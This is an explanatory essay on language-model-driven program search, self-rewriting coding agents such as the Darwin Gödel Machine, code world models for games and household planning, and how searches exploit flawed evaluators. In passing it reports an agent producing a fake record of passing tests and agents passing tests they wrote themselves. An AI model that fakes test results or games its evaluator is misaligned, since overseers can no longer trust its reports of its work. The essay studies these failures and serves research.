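$$\text{rank}(u) + c \cdot \frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + V(u)}.$$

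Here $\text{rank}(u)$ runs from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best, and $n$ is the number of programs in the tree. $V(u)$ counts $u$ and all its descendants, and $N$ is the sum of $V(u)$ over all programs in the tree. The constant $c$ sets how much the search favours programs it has rarely revised.

Suppose $c = 1$ and a first draft has led to two revisions, A and B. A has the best score, but four attempts to improve it all scored worse. The tree now holds seven programs, with $N = 17$. A's value is $1 + 0.59/6 \approx 1.10$. The second-best program has no descendants, and its value is $0.83 + 0.59/2 \approx 1.13$, so the system revises it next and can return to A later.

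In genomics, the task was to combine measurements of gene activity in single cells from different laboratories. Each laboratory's equipment and procedures affect the data, and the software must remove these effects without erasing real biological differences. Aygün and colleagues ran searches for 87 methods, scoring candidates on one dataset and then testing the winners on six others. Forty of the 87 beat every published method on a public leaderboard.

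Most of the forty drew heavily on human ideas. Twenty-nine combined pairs of methods from earlier searches, and most of those searches had started from published methods. Only five came from ideas that AI research tools had proposed. The best of the forty improved on the top published method by 14 per cent. It corrected the data with one method, ComBat, and then applied another. This combination was new to the leaderboard, but scientists had already invented both methods.

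The epidemic results call for more caution. American research teams submit weekly forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) combines them into a single forecast that is usually hard to beat. Aygün and colleagues produced 14 models that beat it. The test covered forecasts made on only three dates in April 2025, although each one covered 52 states and territories and four time horizons. The teams had also forecast live, while Google's models were tested after the fact. A separate comparison over the whole 2024–25 season is better evidence, though it was also retrospective. It gave one of Google's models an average error score of 26, against 29 for the combined forecast.

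A widely used Python function for calculating integrals gets some difficult ones wrong. Aygün and colleagues collected 38 of these with known answers, used 19 to search for a better program, and tested it on the other 19. The standard function failed on all 19 test integrals, while the new program came within 3 per cent of the correct answer on 17.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The searches described so far use one program to improve another. A coding agent is also a program, so a search can use the agent to improve its own code. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Changes to real AI systems almost never come with such a proof, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

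The first agent was a language model with Python code that let it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the records of its attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes one new feature for itself, and adds the feature to its code. The resulting agent takes the benchmark. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

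Over 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that the best agent solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a multi-language coding benchmark, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. SWE-bench Verified's faulty tests make the absolute scores hard to interpret, but they can't easily explain so large a rise on the same benchmark. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, lists some of the features behind the gains, including better editing tools and a record of failed attempts. The improved agents still did better when run on a different language model, so the features weren't useful only with the original one.

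The system improved the code around its language model, but the model itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench runs, kept the same weights throughout. The agents also could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and humans chose the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training code.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two versions of the search, each with one part removed. In one, only the original agent made modifications. In the other, the system always built on its newest agent instead of choosing from the archive. Both versions did worse than the full system, so self-modification and the archive each contributed. According to Sakana AI, some of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, and a search that kept only the top scorer might have discarded them.

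Researchers have since loosened some of the restrictions. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) uses records of past runs from different branches of the family tree to guide each change. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), evaluates an agent by its own score and by how promising its whole lineage is.

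### How much of the loop a search needs

Revising good programs seems to help. To test whether evolution was helping, Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same starting program every time. This did worse than the full system on both problems they tried. Aygün and colleagues found that, on 16 data-science competitions, tree search clearly beat the best of 1,000 independent answers from a language model.

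The case for any particular evolutionary method is weaker. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that optimise recommendation and ranking software, none of which had been compared with a random search on the same budget. It also cites a finding by Oved and colleagues that the ranking of search strategies can reverse when the budget changes, so the best method for 100 candidates may not be the best for 10,000.

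Some successful searches are very simple. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports breaking ten records for packing circles, at a cost of $28. Its system is one Python script that calls a language model once per round. It proposes programs, scores them and continues from the best, keeping only that one program instead of a population or an archive.

This makes it harder to classify an ordinary coding agent that runs its tests, sees one fail and revises the code. The agent has a space of possible edits, a language model that proposes them, tests that evaluate them and a limited budget. But it usually continues from its latest version, even when that version is no better than the one before. It also relies on the error message to work out what went wrong, whereas a score only shows how good a candidate is.

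When an agent revises a program until its tests pass, it seems best to call this debugging, and to call it search only if the agent compares versions and can go back to a better one. Debugging ends once the tests pass, so ten times the budget may change nothing, while a search for a faster kernel can keep going because there may always be a faster one. In practice, the two overlap. Among other features, the Darwin Gödel Machine gave itself the ability to write several solutions and rank them, which turns a debugging agent into a small search. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) puts agents that design and run their own experiments inside an evolutionary search.

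If an agent can change the tests as well as the code, passing the tests may show only that they agree with the code. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes a run in which an agent added a feature to its own code and spent about three minutes debugging it until every test it had written passed.

### What the evaluator and the budget allow

A search finds only programs that score well under its evaluator. In AutoML-Zero, when Real and colleagues scored programs on a single task, the evolved programs contained that task's answer as fixed numbers. The programs did not have to learn unless they were scored on many tasks with different answers.

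Someone therefore has to write an evaluator that measures what they want, and this can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve, found that these users spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. Some problems have no automatic evaluator. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, which leaves out much of biology and chemistry. An evaluator that looks sound can still reward cheating, as when the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a fake record of passing tests.

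The budget also limits a search, because the valuable change may come late. The best single-cell method gained its decisive step, correction with ComBat, on attempt 429 of the 500 allowed. All 500 attempts took about seven hours. If scoring each candidate had required a week of laboratory work, attempt 429 would have come after more than eight years.

AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing per candidate, so 2,000 candidates would take 200,000 hours, or about eight days on 1,000 machines. A hundred hours is enough to time a kernel or train a small neural network many times over, but far too little to train a leading language model from scratch. A search for better ways to train such models therefore has to test its candidates on much smaller models, and some changes that help small models don't help large ones.

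## Programs that simulate a domain so that search can plan in it

The bakery's route program could calculate when the van would reach the school because somebody had given it the driving times. Those times and the rule for adding them up form a very small domain model. Any search for a plan needs such a model, because it has to compare the results of actions nobody has taken yet.

In board games, the rules are the domain model. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, became stronger than the best existing programs at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It used no records of human games, but its programmers gave it the exact rules. These determine which moves are legal, what position follows each move, when the game is over and who has won, so AlphaZero could look ahead by simulating the game exactly.

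### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero looked ahead with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Rémi Coulom described in 2006. Most games have far too many continuations to examine them all, so the method plays out a sample of them, sampling more often from moves that have done well so far.

Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of five, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The program moves first, so it can take one (leaving four) or two (leaving three). It has already made five passes, each simulating one game to the end. It won 1 of the 2 games in which it first took one counter, and 2 of the 3 in which it first took two.

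To choose which move to try next, the search computes a value for each:

$$\frac{w}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}.$$

Here $w$ is the number of simulated wins after the move, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the number of passes through the current position. The first term favours moves with a good record, and the second favours moves with few tries. The constant $c$ is often about 1.41. The sixth pass then has four phases:

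1. Selection. Taking one has a value of 0.50 + 1.26 = 1.76, and taking two has 0.67 + 1.03 = 1.70. The search selects taking one, which has the worse record but fewer tries.
2. Expansion. The opponent now faces four counters. An earlier pass tried the reply of taking two, so the search adds the other reply to its tree. The opponent takes one and leaves three.
3. Simulation. From here both sides make random legal moves. The program happens to take one, the opponent takes the last two, and the program loses.
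4. Backpropagation. The search adds the loss to the record of every position it passed through. Taking one has now won only 1 game out of 3, and its value drops to 1.42. The value of taking two is now 1.76, so the seventh pass will try that.

On the opponent's turn, the search favours replies that are good for the opponent. After a few thousand passes, nearly all the tries go to taking two, and the program plays the move it has tried most. This is the right move because it leaves the opponent three counters, and however many the opponent takes, the program can take the rest.

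AlphaZero replaced the random games with a neural network that estimated who was winning and which moves to examine first. Its search still used the rules to generate positions, so the quality of its play depended on them. Suppose a programmer accidentally reverses the counter game's winning condition, so that whoever takes the last counter in the simulator loses. The search runs as before but now settles on taking one counter, which wins the simulated game but loses the real one, and more computing time only strengthens that choice.

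### Where a domain model can come from

Few fields outside games have rules as exact as those of chess. Experts can write a simulator by hand, as engineers do for reactor cores, but this takes a lot of specialist work for each new field.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned its domain model instead of being given one. One neural network turned the current position into a list of numbers, a second computed how a move would change those numbers, and a third used them to estimate who was winning and which moves looked good. The numbers did not have to describe the board recognisably, as long as they led to good predictions of moves and results. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and it also learned dozens of Atari video games. But it had to play an enormous number of games to learn, and its model is stored as network weights, which nobody can check for a missing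 rule.

A language model offers a third way, because it can read a description of the rules and write the simulator as an ordinary program.

| | Written by people | Learned by a neural network | Written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The rules in AlphaZero | MuZero | Code world models |
| Starting material | Expert knowledge | A very large number of games | A description and a few sample games |
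| Can a person read it? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Typical fault | Something the experts left out | Small errors in many places | A missing or misread rule |

A language model can also act as the simulator, by predicting the result of each action as text. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers both approaches. Direct prediction can handle websites and conversations, whose behaviour is hard to write down as rules, while code is more consistent where exact rules exist. The survey also covers Code World Model, a 2025 neural network that predicts the output of programs, but this section uses "code world model" only for simulators that are themselves programs.

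### A language model writes the rules

The main experiment, in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), used ten two-player games. Players can see the whole position in five of them: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, backgammon, and new variants of tic-tac-toe and chess. The other five hide something, such as an opponent's cards: Leduc poker, gin rummy, a bargaining game, and two new games called Quadranto and Hand of war. The researchers invented the four new games so that the language model could not have seen their code in training.

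For each game, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules in English and records of five games that random players had completed. It then wrote a Python program with functions that list the legal moves, compute the position after a move, detect the end of the game and award the points. For games with dice or cards, it also wrote a function that gives the probability of each roll or deal.

The first draft often contained mistakes. The system turned every move in the recorded games into tests, which checked whether the program produced the same next position, legal moves and points as the record. When a test failed, Gemini received the error message and wrote a new version. The system kept the old versions and chose which to repair next, favouring those that passed many tests or had been repaired only a few times. It stopped when a version passed every test or after 500 calls to Gemini. This process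 is the search over programs described in the previous section, with the tests as the evaluator.

Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four took two calls on average, the chess variant five, and backgammon 17. The programs for all five fully visible games were right at least 99.9 per cent of the time on 10,000 moves from other games.

Gemini also wrote functions that estimate how good a position is, which can replace the random games in the simulation phase. The system had no correct estimates to test them against, so it ran tournaments between them in the simulated game and kept the winner. The functions helped in only two of the ten games.

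Games with hidden information needed another function. In a simplified poker game with only a jack, a queen and a king, a player who holds the king can deduce that the opponent has the jack or the queen, so a search has to allow for both. Gemini wrote a function that takes everything a player has seen and produces a complete history that could have led to it. The system tested each history by running it through the game's code and checking that the player would have seen the same things. Each pass of the search starts from one possible history, and the search pools the results. The test confirms that a history is possible, but not that the function produces it as often as it should.

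The finished agent made 1,000 passes before every move, usually with ten random games in each. If a random game lasts 30 moves, that is 300,000 simulated moves per decision. A Python program can simulate these in a reasonable time, but calling a language model for each one would be far too slow.

Lehrach and colleagues tested the agent against a random player, against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, and against the same search using the true rules. They report that the agent beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games. The table gives the results for the fully visible games, averaged over playing first and playing second.

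| Game | Wins against Gemini | Wins because Gemini forfeited | Wins / draws / losses against the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 100% | 100% | 7.5 / 0 / 92.5% |
| Connect Four | 100% | 1.5% | 48.5 / 0 / 51.5% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.5% (the rest were draws) | 0% | 0 / 100 / 0% |
| Tic-tac-toe variant | 91% | 0% | 62.5 / 0 / 37.5% |
| Chess variant | 100% | 94.5% | 33.5 / 36.5 / 30% |

Players did not receive a list of legal moves, and they forfeited if they attempted an illegal move or failed to produce a valid one in time. The backgammon and chess results therefore mainly show that a program that lists the legal moves helps an agent obey the rules. The wins at Connect Four and the tic-tac-toe variant are much better evidence that looking ahead helps, because Gemini hardly ever forfeited those games.

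Lehrach and colleagues say their agent played about as well as the one with the true rules, with neither clearly winning at any game. That is about right for Connect Four and the chess variant, but at backgammon their agent lost more than nine games in ten. The cause is unclear, since its backgammon programs got 99.93 per cent of the test moves right. Some programs may have had the wrong odds for the dice, which the tests could easily have missed because five recorded games reveal little about probabilities.

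Gin rummy was the clearest failure. After 500 calls, the program still got about a quarter of the test moves wrong, and Lehrach and colleagues suspect the complicated scoring was the cause. The agent forfeited 94 per cent of its gin rummy games against the search with the true rules, yet it counts as having beaten Gemini, which forfeited even more often. The agent had a losing record against Gemini only in Hand of war, with 68 wins and 118 losses, 50 of them by forfeit.

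Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and much stronger language models now exist. A newer model would probably play better without a simulator but also write better simulators, so the comparison could come out differently today. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) repeated the Connect Four test with a newer but small model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Search using the rules the model wrote won 29 of 30 games against the same model choosing moves directly, and the direct player made no illegal moves.

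### Planning household tasks

The same idea can work for chores, although a home is harder to describe than a board. *TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it in VirtualHome, a simulated apartment with hundreds of objects. The agent can see only the room it is in, and not inside closed cupboards.

A language model first translates the request into conditions that a program can check. "Put the clean mug in the fridge" might become "the mug is clean" and "the mug is inside the fridge". The language model then suggests where to look until the agent has found every object it needs.

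To predict what actions do, the language model writes two short Python functions for each type of action. One checks whether the action is possible, and the other updates the objects involved. The functions for opening things work on a fridge as well as a cupboard, so a few functions cover a very large number of actions. The model used only about 4,000 output tokens (pieces of text) to write all the functions for the experiment.

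The system then searches for a plan with a method called A\*. It always extends the partial plan with the lowest value of

$$f = \text{number of actions so far} + 3 \times \text{number of conditions not yet met}.$$

The search scores each partial plan by adding its number of actions to three times the number of conditions left to meet, and it extends the plan with the lowest score first. The three is a rough guess at how many actions a condition usually takes. A plan of four actions with one condition left scores 4 + 3 = 7, so the search extends it before a plan of two actions with two conditions left, which scores 2 + 6 = 8. Because the guess can be too high, the first complete plan is not always the shortest. The language model also removes pointless actions from the list, such as closing a cupboard straight after opening it.

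Using GPT-4.1, TESS completed 85.1 per cent of tasks of familiar kinds. The best competing method that also used GPT-4.1 and saw only part of the home completed 59.0 per cent. For tasks with new objects, the figures were 71.4 and 36.0 per cent. On new kinds of task, the lead was smaller, at 74.7 against 64.7 per cent, and a method that could see the whole home did as well as TESS. On ALFWorld, a second household simulator, TESS completed 96.4 per cent of one set of tasks and 98.5 per cent of another.

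The search method made a considerable difference. A version that tried plans in order of length, shortest first, completed 64.4 per cent of tasks within the limit of 500 search steps. A\* raised this to 78.5 per cent. Removing pointless actions added only another 1.5 points, but it halved the average number of search steps.

VirtualHome is a Python program that updates a list of objects and their relations, so short Python functions can reproduce its behaviour very closely. But a mug in a real kitchen can slip or break, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not handle actions with uncertain results or homes that change during planning.

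### When accurate predictions lead to bad plans

The usual way to judge a domain model is to count how many single steps it predicts correctly. According to Li and colleagues, language models trained for the purpose reach about 99 per cent on structured text environments such as ALFWorld. This sounds nearly perfect, but a plan needs many correct predictions in a row. If errors are independent, the chance that all 30 predictions in a 30-step plan are right is

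$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74.$$

About one plan in four would contain at least one wrong prediction. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, that share would fall to about 3 per cent.

Some of these errors don't affect the result, and an agent can recover from some others by replanning after every real step. But a search compares many plans and chooses the one that looks best, so if an error makes a bad plan look excellent, the search is likely to choose it. A search over programs finds the gaps in its evaluator in the same way.

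The errors of a written program are also correlated. If the program is missing a rule, it is wrong every time that rule applies, though it may be right everywhere else. A program with a given average accuracy can therefore be harmless for one planner and disastrous for another.

Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a different gap between prediction and success in *Mind-Studio*. Their system, also called Mind-Studio, has a language model write simulators of Atari games. The screen does not show everything that affects these games, so two moments that look identical can develop differently. The language model receives a description of the game and recorded moments chosen to include rare events such as collisions, then writes the simulator in a single pass, without repairs.

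The simulator previews where the player's character would be a fraction of a second after each possible action. A second language model reads these previews and chooses an action. On the platform game *Montezuma's Revenge*, 48.7 per cent of the previews for the chosen actions matched the real game exactly, compared with 0.3 per cent for an earlier system, PoE-World.

Yet the planner reached five of the eight goals with either system. It also reached five with previews from the real game, so even perfect predictions did not help it reach more. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the planner instead, it reached all eight goals with the real game's previews but only five with Mind-Studio's. A weak planner can therefore fail to benefit from good predictions, and a stronger one may need better predictions than Mind-Studio provides.

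Dong and colleagues compared 56 pairs of systems across four games and report that the more accurate system did at least as well as the other in 44. Those 44 include 28 ties. The more accurate system did better in 16 pairs and worse in 12, which is close to what chance would produce. Each score came from a single run, so luck may have hidden a real effect. The planner only compared short previews of single actions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a tree search would have used the same simulators.

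Aguilar Martín studied tree search directly, using the small chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues' experiment. He added one rule, under which the side with more pieces wins if both generals are still on the board after 100 moves. He compared a program that included this rule with one that treated such games as draws.

Random players seldom reach move 100 with unequal forces, and the rule decided only 2.5 per cent of their games. Search programs, which play more carefully, reached move 100 much more often, in 28 to 43 per cent of games depending on the measurement. Tests drawn from random games can therefore easily miss a rule that matters a lot in good play.

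The incomplete program was right about more than 98 per cent of the positions its search visited, but scored only 40.4 per cent against an opponent with the full rules, counting draws as half a win. Under the same conditions, a player with the full rules scored 49.5 per cent against another player with the full rules. Each pairing played 2,400 games, so the 9.1-point difference is unlikely to be luck.

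This incomplete program was handwritten to isolate the one missing rule. Aguilar Martín also gave GPT-5.4 mini the incomplete rules 20 times. Nine of the resulting programs passed every test, and all nine did worse in play, by 15.4 points on average, though they may also have had other faults.

The chance that the tests will miss a rule is easy to calculate. If the rule affects a fraction $r$ of random games, then $N$ independent games all miss it with probability

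$$(1-r)^N.$$

With $r = 0.0253$, the probability of never seeing the rule in 40 games is about 0.36. It takes 117 games to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

However, in 120 further attempts with two sizes of GPT-5.4, none of the programs included the missing rule, even though the larger samples almost always contained games that the rule had decided. Aguilar Martín then found that his error messages had left out the correct results. He added them and tried 12 more times, but every program still lacked the rule. When the written description included the rule, the model got it right without any repairs.

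He concludes that these models translate rules into code but do not infer them from examples. That is a broad conclusion from attempts to repair one rule in one game with one family of models, but it fits the bakery's problem with intention, where good programming could not supply the school's deadline. He also found that small games with complete rules caused no such trouble. For tic-tac-toe, he checked a written program on all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play.

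A better test would use positions that a good player reaches. Aguilar Martín tested this with Beacon, a game with hidden information that he built for the purpose. He wrote a deliberately faulty function for working out the hidden state, and it passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games. A player using that function then lost every game, when a correct function would have let it win half. Replacing one of the random games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault.

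The competent player in that test used the true rules of Beacon, which Aguilar Martín had because he wrote the game. Anyone who already has the true rules as a program has little need for a language model to write them. Without the true rules, the test cases have to come from real experience and include the rare situations that good plans lead to.

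## Whether written models and evaluators would carry search into many more fields

Language models have so far written simulators for small games and simulated homes. The larger hope is that machine programming would bring search to fields that have hardly used it. The argument has four steps:

1. Search does well where a cheap, accurate domain model and evaluator exist.
2. Most fields lack them, largely because people have to write them by hand.
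3. Machine programming can write them cheaply.
4. Search will therefore extend to many more fields.

The steps don't quite follow from one another, because a search needs models and evaluators that are accurate as well as ones that require few resources, and step 3 addresses only the resources. Most of the argument's problems concern accuracy, though steps 1 and 2 also have problems.

### Whether a good model and evaluator are enough

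A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei argues that this kind of gap decides what AI will learn to do, and his "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, the score closely follows real quality, and the score ranks solutions instead of just passing or failing them. Wei was writing mainly about training, but search benefits from the same properties.

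Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks so far, and most benchmarks are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei notes, benchmarks that are hard to verify are unlikely to become popular, so there are few failures on them to compare with the successes.

Even a perfect model and evaluator leave the search with a huge number of options. If there are $b$ options at each step, the number of plans with $d$ steps is

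$$b^d.$$

With ten options per step, there are a million possible six-step plans and a trillion twelve-step plans. A computer that simulates a million plans a second can try all the six-step plans in one second but needs about 12 days for the twelve-step plans. Making the simulator ten times faster only lets it search plans one step longer in the same time.

The usual reply is that a good search examines very few of these plans. AlphaZero used a neural network to choose which moves to examine first, and the household planner counted the conditions a partial plan had not yet met. But such a search needs a score that can distinguish promising partial plans from hopeless ones.

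In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It did best where the score rose smoothly as candidates improved, and sometimes did poorly on the others. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. Counting the cylinders that touch gives no credit for a near miss. A score based on the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful.

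AlphaEvolve also got more out of each call to the language model, because most of the programs it wrote searched for an answer instead of constructing one directly. Each program had a fixed time limit of, say, 100 seconds to find the best answer it could. One slow call could then set off a fast search through millions of candidates. This works only if scoring a candidate takes very little computing.

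Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but were missed because nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. So an accurate evaluator that takes little compute to run seems necessary for this kind of search but isn't sufficient.

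### Whether labour is what most fields lack

In some fields, writing the code is the main obstacle. The people who run a booking website, for example, know exactly what should happen when a customer cancels, and somebody only has to turn this into a simulator. In mathematics, even this step often takes little work. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve usually took them no more than a few hours.

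In other fields, nobody knows what a model should contain. Lavin and colleagues point out that simulations of systems with many interacting scales, such as molecules, cells and organs, often run into "hidden" or unknown physics. Computing power can also be the obstacle. Scientists know the equations for flowing air and water very well, but a direct simulation has to follow the smallest eddies. No computer could do this for something as large as the climate, even though a language model could write the program in minutes.

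To test what happens when the knowledge is missing, Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 mini recorded games without the rules and asked it to write the simulator. It wrote five programs each for the small chess variant and Trike, a little-known board game, and none passed the tests. When he supplied the written rules, four out of five passed for each game. When he asked the model directly about Trike, it replied that it did not reliably know the rules but still wrote a complete set, which was wrong.

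The best reply is that data can sometimes fill the gap. A scientist may know the form of an equation but not the constants in it. Lavin and colleagues describe physics-informed neural networks, which learn to fit both the measurements and the known equations, and can estimate the missing constants as they do so. A language model could similarly write the parts of a simulator that people understand and leave a trained network to learn the rest. In 2021, when the paper was written, such networks worked only for fairly simple and well-defined physics. The networks also need measurements, which someone has to collect by experiment if they don't already exist.

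### What a search does with a flawed model

Machine-written models can be cheap. All the language-model calls in Aguilar Martín's study cost about $2. It is harder to tell whether anyone can trust the results, because search demands more of a model than ordinary use does.

Suppose every route takes 90 minutes, but the bakery simulator's estimates are off at random, with a typical error (standard deviation) of five minutes. If a search compares ten routes, the one with the shortest estimate will appear, on average, about eight minutes faster than it is. With a thousand routes, the gap grows to about 16 minutes.

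This alone is no reason to search less. Suppose the routes really do differ, with a standard deviation of $\tau$ minutes, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If both follow a bell curve and are independent, the saving to expect from the winning route is

$$\text{real saving} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} \times \text{apparent saving}.$$

With $\tau = \sigma = 5$, only half of the bakery's apparent saving is real, but a larger search still finds a better route on average.

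The calculation fails when the simulator is much less accurate for some routes than others. It may be excellent for the main road but far too optimistic about a farm track the van has never used. A larger search considers more farm tracks, and eventually one of them ranks best. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) predicts that planning will systematically find and exploit a model's optimistic errors, and so calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model".

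Experiments with robot-control tasks have found this effect. They used neural networks as domain models and, in most cases, a planner that tries random plans, keeps the best and tries more plans like them. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) separates two reasons why such a planner can fail by using the planner's own scoring rule to rate a plan that is known to work. If that plan scores better than the one the planner chose, the search didn't find it, and searching more may help. If it scores worse, the model or the scoring is at fault. The planner failed for the first reason in some tasks and the second in others. Once the model's errors were large, the planner picked the actions that the model overrated most, and larger searches made this worse.

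*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measured the damage from planning for longer. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Written programs have different faults from neural networks, so these percentages don't apply to them. But in Aguilar Martín's chess variant, search also led play towards positions where the missing rule mattered.

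There are several remedies, and each works in some circumstances.

**Trial and correction** is probably the best remedy where a failed trial does little harm. The agent acts, compares the result with the model's prediction, and repairs the model. If the van gets stuck on the farm track, for example, the agent can change the simulator to exclude that route.

A planner can use several models and distrust any plan on which they disagree. This catches random mistakes, but not those caused by a fact missing from the description that all the models share. Aguilar Martín's programs all lacked the same rule, so comparing them would not have revealed the omission.

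*pico-WAM* (2026) names two established ways to use a model cautiously: accounting for its uncertainty during search, and simulating only a few steps at a time. Both lose some of the foresight that makes a model useful.

**Held-out checks.** The formula for the chance that tests miss a rule also puts a limit on undetected faults. Let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of random games in which a program goes wrong. Since $(1-\varepsilon)^N \leq e^{-\varepsilon N}$, if the program passes $N$ independent games, one can say with confidence $1-\delta$ that

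$$\varepsilon \leq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

After 2,000 random games without a mismatch, one can be 95 per cent confident that the program goes wrong in at most 0.15 per cent of such games. Aguilar Martín proves a bound of this form for the functions that work out hidden information. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the game, but it covers only play like that in the test, and a strong planner plays differently. Covering every situation with random play can take roughly $b^d$ games, so the number of checks grows exponentially, as the search does. Looking for faults deliberately can be much faster. In his game Beacon, this exposed the faulty function after 17 positions, though he warns that the work could also grow exponentially in other games.

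### Gaming the evaluator

Evaluators have the same weakness, because anything that raises the score counts as progress.

Georgiev and colleagues saw the search exploit flaws in the evaluator even in mathematics, where the definition of success is usually exact. Some problems ask for a function that is positive everywhere. A computer can check the function only at a limited number of points, so the search can find one that is positive at all of them but negative somewhere in between. When the evaluator relied on a cheap language model, the search also exploited the model's unreliable answers. In *Evaluator implementation patterns*, Google Cloud tells AlphaEvolve's users not to have a language model calculate scores at all.

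The same guidance recommends partial credit because it speeds up the search, but partial credit also creates new ways to score well without succeeding. In an example from *pico-WAM*, two models each chose a 12-step plan for moving a block from the same 256 candidates. Neither plan moved the block, but one scored better because it left the agent closer to the block. An evaluator that gave credit only for moving the block would have avoided this, but it would have provided nothing to guide the search until a plan succeeded by luck.

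One answer is to use two evaluators, a quick, approximate one to guide the search and a slow, strict one to check the winner. For a mathematical construction, the strict check can be a proof. Somebody can also inspect the winning candidates, close any loophole they used, and run the search again. This seems to work well only when people can recognise a cheat, and the faulty coding benchmarks described earlier suggest that even paid reviewers miss a lot.

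Machine programming makes evaluators less work to write and patch, but someone still has to know what counts as success. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it.

### Four cases

**A new board game** comes closest to meeting the argument's conditions, because its rules are complete and written down, and they define who wins. When Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 mini the full rules of his modified chess variant, all 20 of its programs passed the tests. Search using those programs scored 47.1 per cent against search using the true game, 2.4 points less than a player with the true game would have scored. A new game has no supply of test positions from good play, since nobody is good at it yet. Players can get these positions by playing against the program and correcting it when it misjudges one. If the game is long and has many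 moves, it will also need a good way to judge unfinished positions.

A warehouse has a known layout, records of past orders and an obvious score, such as orders packed per hour. The solution can also be a program, such as a rule that assigns orders to workers. AlphaEvolve requires this because it can only express its solutions as algorithms (AIwire, 2025). The closest tested case is Google's rule for assigning jobs to machines, which AlphaEvolve developed in a simulator and Google then measured in live use.

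The warehouse has no record of how people would respond to a different system, such as where workers would get in each other's way under a new rule. Its old data also doesn't show that one aisle floods when it rains. The manager can discover such problems by trying the new rule in one part of the building for a week, so errors of this kind are usually tolerable. Evaluator gaming is a bigger worry if the score leaves out breakages or injuries.

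**A drug trial** can't be simulated if nobody understands how the new compound will act in the human body, because a language model can't write that missing knowledge into a simulator. The real evaluator is also extremely slow. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. At two years per trial, testing 500 candidates one after another would take a thousand years. Researchers could instead score candidates by a quick laboratory measurement, but a search would then favour compounds that improve the measurement, whether or not patients get better. Machine programming can still help with the statistics and with planning the trial, and a model fitted to earlier trials may rule out some bad doses, but researchers would still have to give the drug to patients.

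Search in **negotiation** lacks a model of the other side, whose aims are hidden and may change in response to an offer. Li and colleagues' map of existing text-based domain models includes models in executable code for physical, digital and abstract worlds, but none for social ones. Lehrach and colleagues included a bargaining game, but its rules fixed what each item was worth to each player.

A language model can play the other side in a negotiation, and many such simulated users exist. But a search would find what persuades the language model, which may not persuade the actual person. The evaluator is also hard to write, because a negotiator often has to weigh the price against the future relationship and may not know how much each matters. Nor can the negotiator start over with the same person, who will remember the first attempt.

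So the argument works well for the board game and fairly well for the warehouse. In the other two cases, a lack of code was not the main obstacle. More fields probably resemble the warehouse than the board game, in that a written model would be useful but would need repeated correction from real experience.

### Practice grounds for training

A parallel argument applies to training. In reinforcement learning, an AI system needs an environment to act in and a grader to score the result. These correspond to the domain model and the evaluator in a search, and people have mostly had to write them. If machines can write them, AI systems could practise many more kinds of task.

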